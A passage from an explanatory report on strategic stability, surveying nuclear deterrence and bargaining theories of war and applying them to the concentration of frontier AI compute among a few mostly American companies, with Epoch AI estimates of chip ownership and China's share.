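# Strategic stability when frontier AI capability is concentrated in few actors

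## What do strategic stability and frontier AI capability mean?

Strategic stability is a condition between rival powers in which no side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build up its forces. American strategists developed the idea for nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, and Washington and Moscow later adopted a version of it in their arms talks. Analysts now apply the same vocabulary to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A few companies, most of them in one country, build those systems, so AI power is unevenly distributed. Whether such an imbalance can be stable depends partly on what strategists meant by "stability".

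### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could still frighten each other into war. He returned to the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks he is about to shoot, and so on, which gives each a reason to fire first in self-defence.

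Schelling then tried to model the spiral mathematically. Suppose each side gets 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, where *h* is below 1 because both sides prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. Suppose also that the rival has a known probability *P* of attacking irrationally or by accident. A side that attacks then has an expected payoff of (1 − *P*)*h*. A side that waits gets 1 if the rival doesn't attack and −*h* if it does, for an expected payoff of (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Attacking has the higher expected payoff when *P* is greater than 1 − *h*.

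In Schelling's example, *h* is 0.5, so the tipping point is an even chance. If each side has a 0.2 chance of lashing out, neither attacks deliberately. If each has a 0.8 chance, both do. When one side has a 0.8 chance and the other only 0.2, the steadier side attacks in self-defence, and the erratic one, which would otherwise have waited, expects this and attacks as well. Schelling wanted to know whether small fears multiply into larger ones. In this first model they do not. A deliberate attack is either certain or does not happen, depending on which side of the threshold the risk falls.

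A side can therefore be better off if it limits its own ability to launch a surprise attack, because its rival then has less to fear. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault, and said that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategists usually split strategic stability into two parts. Crisis stability, or first-strike stability, means that neither side has an incentive to use its weapons first when relations are at their worst. Arms-race stability means that neither has an incentive to enlarge or improve its arsenal. Pollack, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, treats "crisis" and "first-strike" stability as synonyms, but James Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, distinguishes them. For him, first-strike stability concerns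 hardware, such as missile accuracy and silo hardness, while crisis stability also includes panic, bad advice and poor communication. Cold War modellers could quantify the hardware and tended to neglect the human factors.

Acton also argues that the two parts are one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears a first strike can launch within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. This seems to be part of why he sent missiles to Cuba. Fear of a first strike has led governments to do dangerous things with their forces, though it has never led to nuclear use.

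Officials adopted the idea late, in a joint statement of June 1990 in which the United States and the Soviet Union defined stability as a state of relations "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike". The PIR Center's *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability* (2023) dates the concept to the talks around that statement, which is some thirty years too late if one counts Schelling. According to the paper, the term replaced "equality and equal security", which negotiators had used in the 1970s. In 1990 the two governments instead promised to put fewer warheads on each missile or bomber and to favour weapons that could survive an attack.

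Others define strategic stability more broadly. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) called for a definition that covers ways to prevent any military confrontation between nuclear-armed states, and some governments use the term to mean peaceful relations in general. Acton would limit the term to changes in military posture that arise from fear of a rival's first use, because the remedies for that fear (better warning, harder targets, hotlines) differ from the remedies for other causes of war. His narrower definition is also better for an argument about AI, but the incentive to strike first must include the wish to stop a rival's rise, which his wording covers only in part.

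### Why survival counted for more than equal numbers

Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that nuclear weapons can deter an attack only if they can survive it. He thought the common 1950s belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancelled each other out was badly wrong. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make attack a folly, even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack on it would still be on the order of one in a million.

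On this view, deterrence depended on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a force had to clear to provide one, and a count of bombers and missiles doesn't show whether it can clear them. The force had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, and it had to survive the attack. Someone had to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons then had to reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences and destroy their targets despite shelters or evacuation.

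Schelling made the same point with gunfighters. Two men with revolvers are equal, since either can kill the other, but the situation is extremely tense because whoever shoots first lives. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. By the same reasoning, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival.

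Schelling's calculations about a missile duel suggest that large arsenals on both sides can be more stable than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. An attacker needs a little over 200 missiles against an arsenal of 200. It needs more than 800 against an arsenal of 400, because it must now destroy three-quarters of them, and more than 2,400 against an arsenal of 800. With large arsenals, a side that falls somewhat behind therefore has no reason to panic. Schelling called the model greatly simplified and offered it as a reason to judge each case on its merits, not as a general argument for arms races.

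The logic also reversed some ordinary judgements about weapons. A missile accurate enough to destroy the enemy's missiles gives its owner a reason to strike first, while one that can hit only cities does not. Schelling therefore thought each side might do well to hope the other's submarines stayed hidden. Acton thinks such forces, which governments bought on their own outside any treaty, did more than anything else to keep Cold War crises stable.

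The historian of strategy David Yost has challenged the theory by pointing to the 1970s, when the Soviet Union kept building long after it had a credible second strike. Acton answers that a secure force was necessary but not sufficient for a state to stop building, and that the fair test is whether states start to build when they fear for their forces. The Soviet build-up after the Berlin and Cuban crises fits that pattern. Acton's answer is reasonable, but it leaves the theory better at explaining why arms races begin than at predicting that they will end.

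Acton reports that many Chinese writers treat balance and symmetry as part of what strategic stability means, and so doubt that the classic concept can apply to relations between China and a stronger United States. Schelling and Wohlstetter, however, reasoned that the weaker side can be secure with far fewer weapons, provided that enough of them would survive an attack. If so, stability under an unequal AI balance depends on whether AI gives the weaker side anything that would also survive.

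### Punishment, denial and two reasons to attack early

Deterrence, in Schelling's sense, is the use of threats to keep an adversary from doing something, together with the assurance that the adversary will be left alone if they comply. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, writes that this requires the adversary to understand the threat, believe it and care about what it puts at risk. The adversary must also believe the assurance, because if they expect punishment either way, they have no reason to hold back.

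Deterrence works by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with harm in return, and the standard case is nuclear retaliation against its cities. Deterrence by denial makes an attacker expect to fail, as when an army digs in along a border. A Royal Australian Navy (2025) paper traces the definition of denial to the scholar Glenn Snyder in 1960. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal of defence policy, describes denial as making the target "indigestible", or too hard to take and hold.

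Denial has practical advantages. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, notes that a state can demonstrate its defences in exercises but can't easily demonstrate its willingness to punish. Defences also remain useful if deterrence fails. But they can be destabilising. Acton observes that missile defences might "mop up" the few weapons left after a first strike, and a rival who fears this has a motive to attack early. With AI, denial and punishment can be hard to tell apart. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed regime, states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The sabotage works by denial if it stops the project and by punishment if it only makes the project expensive.

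Attacks motivated by fear also come in two kinds, which writers often confuse. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes a rival is about to attack. Soviet war planning in the 1960s relied entirely on preemption, partly because Soviet leaders were convinced that the United States planned the same. A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A secure second-strike capability considerably reduces the fear of an imminent attack, because striking first would no longer disarm the other side. It does less to reduce the fear of a rival's growth, which continues whether or not either side's missiles are safe.

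### Compute, frontier AI and what may follow

Five terms describe the AI side of the comparison, and they differ in how much reality stands behind them.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Analysts count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs, or in chips. Because chips differ, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. People can count compute at least roughly, but it is an input to AI capability, and Lonergan lists it as one of three, alongside algorithms and data.

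Frontier AI also exists, by definition, because some systems are always the most capable of their day. A model can leave the frontier without getting worse, because a rival releases a better one. Today's frontier systems grew out of large language models, the family that includes GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether any existing system qualifies, partly because they disagree about which tasks and which humans to count. No single test would settle the question for everyone.

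Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point defines it more strictly, as AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field, and suggests that people might take time to recognise its arrival.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep doing so. Like the previous two terms, it is conjectural, but it concerns power rather than machines. The lead must last, and the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, though enormous, ended after four years. The Modern War Institute article presents arguments for and against AI providing such an advantage. A superintelligent system might override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command, giving its first owner a crushing lead. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has found that broadly useful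 technologies, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than having invented them.

### The puzzle, and the limits of the word "stable"

Nuclear strategists reasoned about states that owned weapons. They could ask how many warheads would survive an attack and what those warheads would then destroy. Analysts of AI mostly count chips, and companies hold most of them. A chip destroys nothing by itself, and the same chip may serve a weapons laboratory or an online shop. Lonergan, following Michael Horowitz, says that AI is more like electricity than a nuclear weapon because it works through other things. The companies also complicate deterrence, since a government might need their help to deter a rival or might want to deter the companies themselves, and their interests need not match those of any state.

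Rivals may also be unable to tell who is ahead. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters, and even then some officials in Washington refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute article predicts no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Rivals could therefore fear falling behind when no one is ahead, or start to fear it too late to make a difference.

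A balance can be stable without being good. The Carnegie Moscow Center notes that the Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other while their proxies fought in the Middle East and southern Africa, and that several times one side wrongly believed missiles were on their way. The balance held, but it was dangerous, and unfair to the people who died in the proxy wars. Robert Jervis, whom Acton quotes, worried that too much stability "could make the world safe for coercion and violence", because fear of an unintended war helps restrain the strong. AI could make this problem worse. If one state or company ever held a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals might be unable to strike it or catch up. This situation could count as stable even though the winner could dictate terms to everyone else.

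## What does theory predict about parity, asymmetry and the costs of war?

Scholars of war have long disagreed about whether an unequal balance of power is dangerous. Some expect peace from parity, or roughly equal power between rivals, while others expect it from preponderance, a large advantage for one of them. The two camps argued for decades without a precise account of why states fight. More recent theorists began with that question and with the fact that war is costly for both sides.

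### The bargaining range

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two governments that know a war will be costly don't agree on a settlement beforehand. A settlement might give each of them more than war would, so the expectation of gaining from war isn't enough to explain why they fight.

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, such as territory. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, whoever wins. A's expected payoff from war is then *p* − *a*, and B's is (1 − *p*) − *b*.

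Now suppose they settle peacefully and A takes a share *x*, leaving B with 1 − *x*. A prefers this to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than (1 − *p*) − *b*, which means *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both states therefore prefer a settlement to war for any *x* between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, which is called the bargaining range.

With an even chance of winning and costs of 0.1 each, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, it runs from 0.7 to 0.9. A insists on more and B accepts less, but the range is still 0.2 wide because its width is *a* + *b*, the sum of the two sides' costs. Parity therefore leaves no more room for agreement than preponderance does, while doubling the costs doubles the room. A shift in the odds narrows the range only near the extremes. If A had a 0.95 chance of winning, the range would run from 0.85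 to 1.05, but nobody can hold more than the whole, so it stops at 1, and B would rather give up everything than fight.

The costs in this calculation are relative to the stakes. Two states with little to win from each other have high costs in Fearon's sense even if few soldiers would die. Conversely, a government that believed superintelligence would settle every future dispute might consider the costs of even a ruinous war low relative to what it could win.

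Fearon's result needs only modest assumptions. It assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with the survival of their state, though he names Hitler as a possible exception, and that the thing in dispute can be divided. Fearon thinks most things can be, at least in principle, since states can add money or concessions on other issues. Princes used to buy and sell land, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But nobody proposed before the Franco-Prussian War that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns as king. A lead in AI could be harder to divide than land if most of its value came from nobody else having one.

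The bargaining range also makes Schelling's worry about surprise attack more precise. Suppose A wins with probability *f* if it strikes first and *s* if B does. A settlement must now give A more than *f* − *a* to keep A from attacking, and less than *s* + *b* to keep B from attacking. With costs of 0.1 each, *f* at 0.55 and *s* at 0.45, the range shrinks to 0.45–0.55, half its former width. With *f* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.4, it disappears. Both sides would still prefer many settlements to a war, but neither could trust the other to keep one. This is a commitment problem, in which a peaceful deal fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it.

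Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to rule out a peaceful deal. European leaders in July 1914 held exaggerated views about the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology for years. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage worsens other causes of war by leaving less room for a deal.

### Why states fight when a bargain exists

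One reason governments fight instead of settling is that each knows things about itself that the other doesn't. Fearon imagines two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If both know the odds are even, each expects to net $30 from fighting, and many splits would give both more than that. If each is certain of winning, each expects to net $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

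Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. If the Russians had known what he knew about the Japanese army and about Russia's weaknesses in the region, they might have compromised over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and the Japanese could not explain how they planned to win without reducing their chances.

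War can also break out when both sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose A knows *p* but does not know *b*, B's cost of fighting. A makes a demand, and B can accept it or fight. A larger demand gives A more if B accepts, but also makes B more likely to fight. Theorists call this the risk-return trade-off, and under broad conditions A's best demand carries some risk of war.

To see how much risk A will take, suppose it believes B's cost of war is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.4, and A's own cost is 0.1. A can be sure of peace if it demands *p*. If it demands *p* + *d* instead, B fights whenever its cost is less than *d*, which happens with probability *d*/0.4. A's expected payoff is *p* + *d* − (*d*/0.4)(0.1 + *d*), where the last term is the chance of war multiplied by what A loses if war comes. This payoff is highest when *d* is 0.15. If the odds of winning are even,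 A therefore demands 0.65 and takes a 37.5 per cent risk of war. A accepts this risk because the larger demand gives it about 0.06 more on average than the safe one.

In this calculation, *p* has no effect on the risk of war. Fearon also found in a 1992 paper that when one side can give the other an ultimatum, the probability of war is the same whichever side is stronger. A stronger state demands more, but its weaker rival will concede more, and the two effects cancel out.

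B cannot avoid the danger by telling A its costs of war, because every B would like A to think it is ready to fight, even a B that is not. A therefore learns nothing from the claim. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German state secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Governments can make a threat more believable by mobilising troops, signing alliances or staking their reputation at home. These measures work because a bluffer would hesitate to take them, partly for fear of starting a war.

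### When do higher costs make war less likely?

Higher costs of war widen the bargaining range, but a wide range doesn't guarantee peace when the sides have private information. The table extends the example above to different costs, keeping the odds of winning even.

| A's cost | B's cost, as A sees it | A's best demand | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.60 | 25% |
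| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.85 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 37.5% |

When A's own cost doubles, a failed demand hurts A more, so it asks for less and the risk falls to 25 per cent. The risk falls by the same amount if every possible value of B's cost rises by 0.1. A then raises its demand, but by less than 0.1, because it now has more to lose if B fights.

The last two rows show why this holds only "usually". If A comes to think that B's cost *might* be much higher but could still be zero, A is tempted to demand more, and the risk of war rises. If A's cost and the whole range of B's possible costs double, the risk is unchanged. A loss that both sides know to be large makes war less likely, but a threat of uncertain damage may not provide one.

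Peace of this kind can also be lopsided. A state known to have more to lose from war will get worse terms, even if war never breaks out.

### Parity against preponderance

Balance-of-power theorists hold that parity restrains all states, because a state facing an equal has to moderate its demands, while one much stronger than its neighbours does not. In *Power Play*, Quinn and Wilkenfeld report another of this school's arguments, that near-equals behave more cautiously because they can't tell who would win. The argument for parity can hold even without many states allying against the strongest. Quincy Wright expected a world of just two powers to be very unstable unless they were almost equal or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross.

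Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski founded and later developed with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980), makes the opposite prediction. A dominant state gets most of what it wants without fighting, and a much weaker state would be foolish to attack it. The danger is greatest when a challenger draws level with the dominant state or begins to overtake it. Uncertainty then gives both sides some hope of winning, whereas the other school expects it to make them cautious.

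Robert Powell (1996) pointed out in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* that power transition and balance-of-power theorists had each described one of two opposing effects. If state B becomes weaker relative to state A, B is more likely to accept any given demand, which power transition theorists stress. But A knows that B is weaker and so demands more, which worries balance-of-power theorists. Neither school had shown which effect was larger.

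Powell built a model to compare them. Two states take turns proposing a division of territory, and each can accept the other's offer, reject it and make another, or attack. Until they agree or fight, each keeps its existing share, which Powell writes as *q* for state A. The ultimatum story does not include this share. In that story, one side imposes a new division and dares the other to reverse it.

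In Powell's terms, a state is dissatisfied if it expects more from war than from what it has now. A is dissatisfied if its chance of winning, *p*, minus its cost of fighting is greater than its existing share, *q*. At most one state can be dissatisfied, because the two chances of winning add up to 1, as do the two existing shares, and fighting is costly for both. If neither is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten war, and the division stays as it is. If one is dissatisfied, the other has to decide how much to concede without knowing how much is needed, so it again faces the risk-return trade-off. The satisfied state will often offer less than would guarantee peace.

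To calculate the probability of war, Powell assumed that each state's cost of fighting was equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The probability then depends only on the gap between *p* and *q*. It equals the gap minus its square for gaps up to 0.5, and stays at 25 per cent for larger gaps.

| Situation | A's chance of winning | A's present share | Gap | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
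| Parity, equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Preponderance, matching shares | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Preponderance, equal shares | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 21% |
| Parity, unequal shares | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 21% |

In the third row, A has an 80 per cent chance of winning but only half the territory. If B's cost of fighting is below 0.4, B does best to concede nothing, and A then attacks with probability 0.3. If B's cost is higher, B offers A something, and the offer rises with the cost. The risk of attack in these cases averages 0.15. B's cost is below 0.4 in 40 per cent of cases and above it in 60 per cent, so the overall risk is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 21 per cent.

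So neither school is right in general. Parity is safe when the existing division is equal, and preponderance is safe when the stronger side already has correspondingly more. The 25 per cent figure depends on the costs Powell chose, but the more important finding, that war is least likely when shares match power, holds for any pattern of costs as long as the states don't like gambling. Powell kept to this view in his book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999).

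The costs of war also determine how large a mismatch between a state's chance of winning and its share the two states can tolerate. If both know that any war would cost each of them at least 0.2, a gap of up to 0.2 carries no risk of war. With a 0.8 chance of winning and a 0.65 share, A would expect at most 0.6 from fighting, so it would not fight.

Defenders of power transition theory can fairly reply that they never blamed parity alone. In their theory, a challenger is dangerous because it has caught up and because it dislikes an order that others designed when it was weak. In Powell's terms, its power (*p*) has risen but its share of the benefits (*q*) has not. His result supports the theory's claim about dissatisfaction but removes the reason to think that danger peaks at parity. On his account, a strong state that keeps gaining power without gaining benefits would be just as dangerous.

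Powell's model assumes that there are only two states, that they agree on the odds of winning, that gaining territory does not make a state stronger, and that the balance of power is fixed. Powell (2006) later found that large, rapid shifts in that balance can cause war through a commitment problem even when neither side has secrets. A state's "share" is also hard to define when the dispute isn't about land. In AI, it might include access to chips, profits, or a say in the rules, and these don't add up to a single number.

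### What the statistics on pairs of states show

Researchers have tried to settle the dispute, usually by taking many pairs of states, or "dyads", over many years and checking whether war starts more often between equals or unequals. *The Balance of Power and War* describes the usual measure of power, an index of national capability known as CINC, which combines a state's share of the world's population, industry and military strength. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) used the same components to estimate each side's chance of winning a war, which is closer to the theorists' *p*. The measures agree closely, so the choice between them probably matters less than the rest of a study's design.

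*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992), the best-known of these studies, examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. It tested seven conditions that scholars had linked to war, including a shared border, an absence of democracy, and roughly equal power. Individually, the conditions were generally associated with war in the expected way. Bremer then analysed them together to separate, for example, the effect of power from the effect of being neighbours. Of the six conditions he listed as characteristic of a dangerous pair, a shared border was the strongest, and neither state being overwhelmingly more powerful ranked fifth.

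This is modest evidence that a very lopsided balance is safer. Parity mattered much less than geography, and "overwhelming" preponderance requires more than a lead. The data also end in 1965, before the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity with the United States. The statistics on nuclear asymmetry are a separate subject and have their own problems.

The number of observations in such studies is also misleading, because the same pair of states appears every year and changes little from one year to the next. In *Dangerous Dyads Revisited*, Buhaug (2005) re-ran Bremer's analysis with newer data and a correction for this. The result he put in his subtitle was that democracies "may not be that peaceful after all".

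Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, examined why parity might be dangerous. He combined data on militarised conflict between states with the ultimatum model, in which fully informed states never fight. He concluded that rivals know least about each other near parity, and that this makes conflict more likely there. If he is right, parity is dangerous mainly because it makes the outcome of a war hard to judge, and two equals with good information about each other should be fairly safe.

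*How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* challenges this explanation. It argues that uncertainty about who would win could cause miscalculation, but on average makes leaders careful. It also criticises using relative power as a stand-in for uncertainty, since two equally strong states can have a good idea of how a war between them would go, while two very unequal states can have no idea. Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, likewise argues that balanced pairs differ from one another, and that uncertainty about the costs of a conflict affects how likely they are to fight. The ultimatum model also gives reason to look at costs.

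A capability ratio doesn't show how powerful the two states are, so a pair of small states and a pair of superpowers can both have a ratio of two to one. But larger and more powerful states have both more ability and more reason to fight, as Hegre (2008) points out in *Gravitating toward War: Preponderance May Pacify, but Power Kills*. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for frontier AI, are among the most powerful in the world, so an average over all pairs of states may make their relations look safer than they are.

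Older studies disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Siverson and Tennefoss found parity more peaceful, while Moul found preponderance more peaceful. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found parity more peaceful in the nineteenth century and preponderance more peaceful in the twentieth, and Mansfield found war least likely at both ends of the scale. Powell suspected that the studies disagreed because almost none accounted for the existing division of benefits, *q*, alongside the distribution of power, *p*. If *p* and *q* usually move together, a study that measures only *p* will give a biased answer. His explanation is plausible but difficult to test, since he admitted that he didn't know how to measure *q*. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) still reports no consensus on whether parity or preponderance triggers more militarised disputes, and attributes part of the confusion to researchers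 forgetting that a state's strength declines with distance.

Even with perfect measures, there would be few relevant cases. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts about one war between great powers per decade over the past five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945. *War Is in the Error Term* extends Fearon's logic to prediction: if wars happen because leaders lack information about each other, scholars looking at the same crisis can't know in advance which way it will go either. Explaining a single war is then rather like explaining why a coin came up heads, although the theory can still identify conditions that make war more likely.

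The statistical evidence slightly favours the view that overwhelming preponderance is safer than near-equality. It doesn't show that an unequal balance is safe in itself, and it barely tests Powell's claim, because hardly anyone has measured the variable that claim depends on.

### Missile stocks and the danger of having few

The bargaining models treat war as a lottery with fixed costs. With nuclear weapons, the costs depend on how many missiles each side has and who fires first. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito modelled this in a series of papers, the best known of which is *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984). Their equations describe how fast each country in a missile war fires, whether it aims at missiles or cities, and how many missiles and people it has left. From these they derived how many missiles each country needs to deter the other.

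In Schelling's missile duel, a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack. In a simplified version, every two missiles an attacker fires destroy one on the ground, so a country needs 100 missiles plus half as many as its rival has. If both have 200, an all-out strike by either leaves the other with exactly 100, and both are just about safe.

On a graph with one country's missiles along the bottom and the other's up the side, the points at which both can deter form a cone that opens upwards and to the right from a tip at 200 missiles each. Within this region of mutual deterrence, the two sides can have unequal stocks. The weaker side needs 300 missiles against 400, and 500 against 800. As stocks grow, the weaker side can tolerate a larger ratio, up to a limit of two to one.

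Below the tip of the cone, equal arsenals do not deter an attack. If each side has 100 missiles, a first strike destroys 50 of the other side's and leaves it with 50, half of what it needs to inflict unacceptable damage in return. Either side could therefore attack without suffering such damage, and each knows this about the other. Intriligator and Brito concluded that an arms race can make war less likely if it moves both sides into the cone, and that disarmament can make war more likely if it moves them out. Complete disarmament is also risky, because the first country to rebuild a handful of missiles would have a large advantage.

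But large stocks are useful only if the weapons are hard to destroy. If better guidance allowed every four missiles to destroy three instead of two, both countries would need 400 missiles instead of 200. If each missile could destroy one or more of the rival's, as a missile with several accurate warheads might, the cone would disappear and no stock would be large enough. An arms race can therefore make both countries safer if they compete to build more missiles, but it makes them less safe if they compete on accuracy.

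The model wrongly treats the ability to attack as a reason to attack. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, well outside any region of mutual deterrence, and did not attack the Soviet Union. In Fearon's framework, a country outside the cone has low costs of war because it can attack with bearable losses. This narrows the bargaining range, but there may still be a deal that both sides prefer to war. The model also leaves out accidents. Every additional missile is one more that someone could launch by mistake, so the safest stock is probably smaller than the model suggests.

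### Predictions to test against AI

These theories disagree about a good deal, but together they give seven predictions that one can check against a world of concentrated AI capability.

1. Peace does not require equality. For given costs of war, a lopsided balance leaves about as much room for a deal as an even one.
2. Higher costs of war make war less likely when both sides know that the costs are high. If the costs rise and become more uncertain at the same time, the risk may stay the same or increase.
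3. War becomes more likely as the gap between power and benefits grows. This applies to a state that gets stronger without getting more, and to one that keeps privileges it could no longer defend.
4. Hidden capabilities and hidden resolve make war more likely, and mere assurances do little to help.
5. An advantage for whoever strikes first narrows the bargaining range. If it is larger than the combined costs of war, no agreement will hold.
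6. A large and rapid shift in power can lead to a preventive attack even when neither side is mistaken about the other.
7. The weaker side can deter the stronger with a smaller force if enough of it would survive an attack. Two small, vulnerable forces are more dangerous than two large ones that are hard to destroy.

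## How concentrated is frontier AI, and who holds it?

Most public counts of AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Few companies publish how many chips they own, so Epoch estimates the numbers from chipmakers' revenue, company filings, analysts' reports and satellite images. Some of these estimates have wide margins of error.

### Compute by owner

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of this compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

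Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, mostly in TPUs, chips it designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. The table combines those estimates with figures for the other hyperscalers from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) and with Epoch AI's figures for CoreWeave and xAI. CoreWeave rents out AI chips, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI developer, now part of SpaceX.

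| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | about 17% |

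"Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, Tesla, and projects championed by governments in countries such as France, Canada and Singapore. Nobody has published a full breakdown.

Such counts go out of date quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents. That was twice as many as in the previous quarter and a tenth of all the AI computing power bought worldwide by the end of 2025.

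### A concentration index, by company and by country

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each holder's share of the total. The index is 1 if one company owns everything and 0.1 if ten companies own a tenth each. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of holders with equal shares that would produce the same index.

For the seven companies named in the table, the squared shares add up to about 0.126. Each unnamed owner is probably smaller than CoreWeave, and even if they were all as large, the total would be only 0.136. AI compute is therefore about as concentrated as if seven or eight companies held equal shares. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 0.18, so ownership by company is below that threshold.

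The same chips are more concentrated when grouped by country. The seven named companies, which together hold 78 per cent of them, are all American. The index would be about 0.62 if none of the "everyone else" chips belonged to Americans, and about 0.91 if all of them did.

| How the chips are grouped | Index | Equal holders with the same index |
|---|---|---|
| By company that owns them | 0.13–0.14 | 7 to 8 |
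| By the owner's country | 0.62–0.91 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| By the country where they are | 0.53–0.56 | 1.8 to 1.9 |

The last row uses the location figures in the next part of this section. American companies also build data centres abroad, which is one reason location looks a little less concentrated than ownership.

Among states, the United States has something close to what bargaining models call preponderance, while among companies there are several rivals of comparable size. Which balance matters depends on whether Washington can direct American companies as if they were one actor, and at present they compete hard with each other.

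### Why estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent

The low figure of just over 5 per cent counts chips that companies based in mainland China bought legally or that Huawei made for them. It excludes smuggled chips, which work just as well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the missing amount in two ways.

One method starts with smuggling cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The known allegations, mostly unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then assumed that investigators detect perhaps a quarter of all smuggling, though the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The other method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sells. Together, the two methods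 give a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

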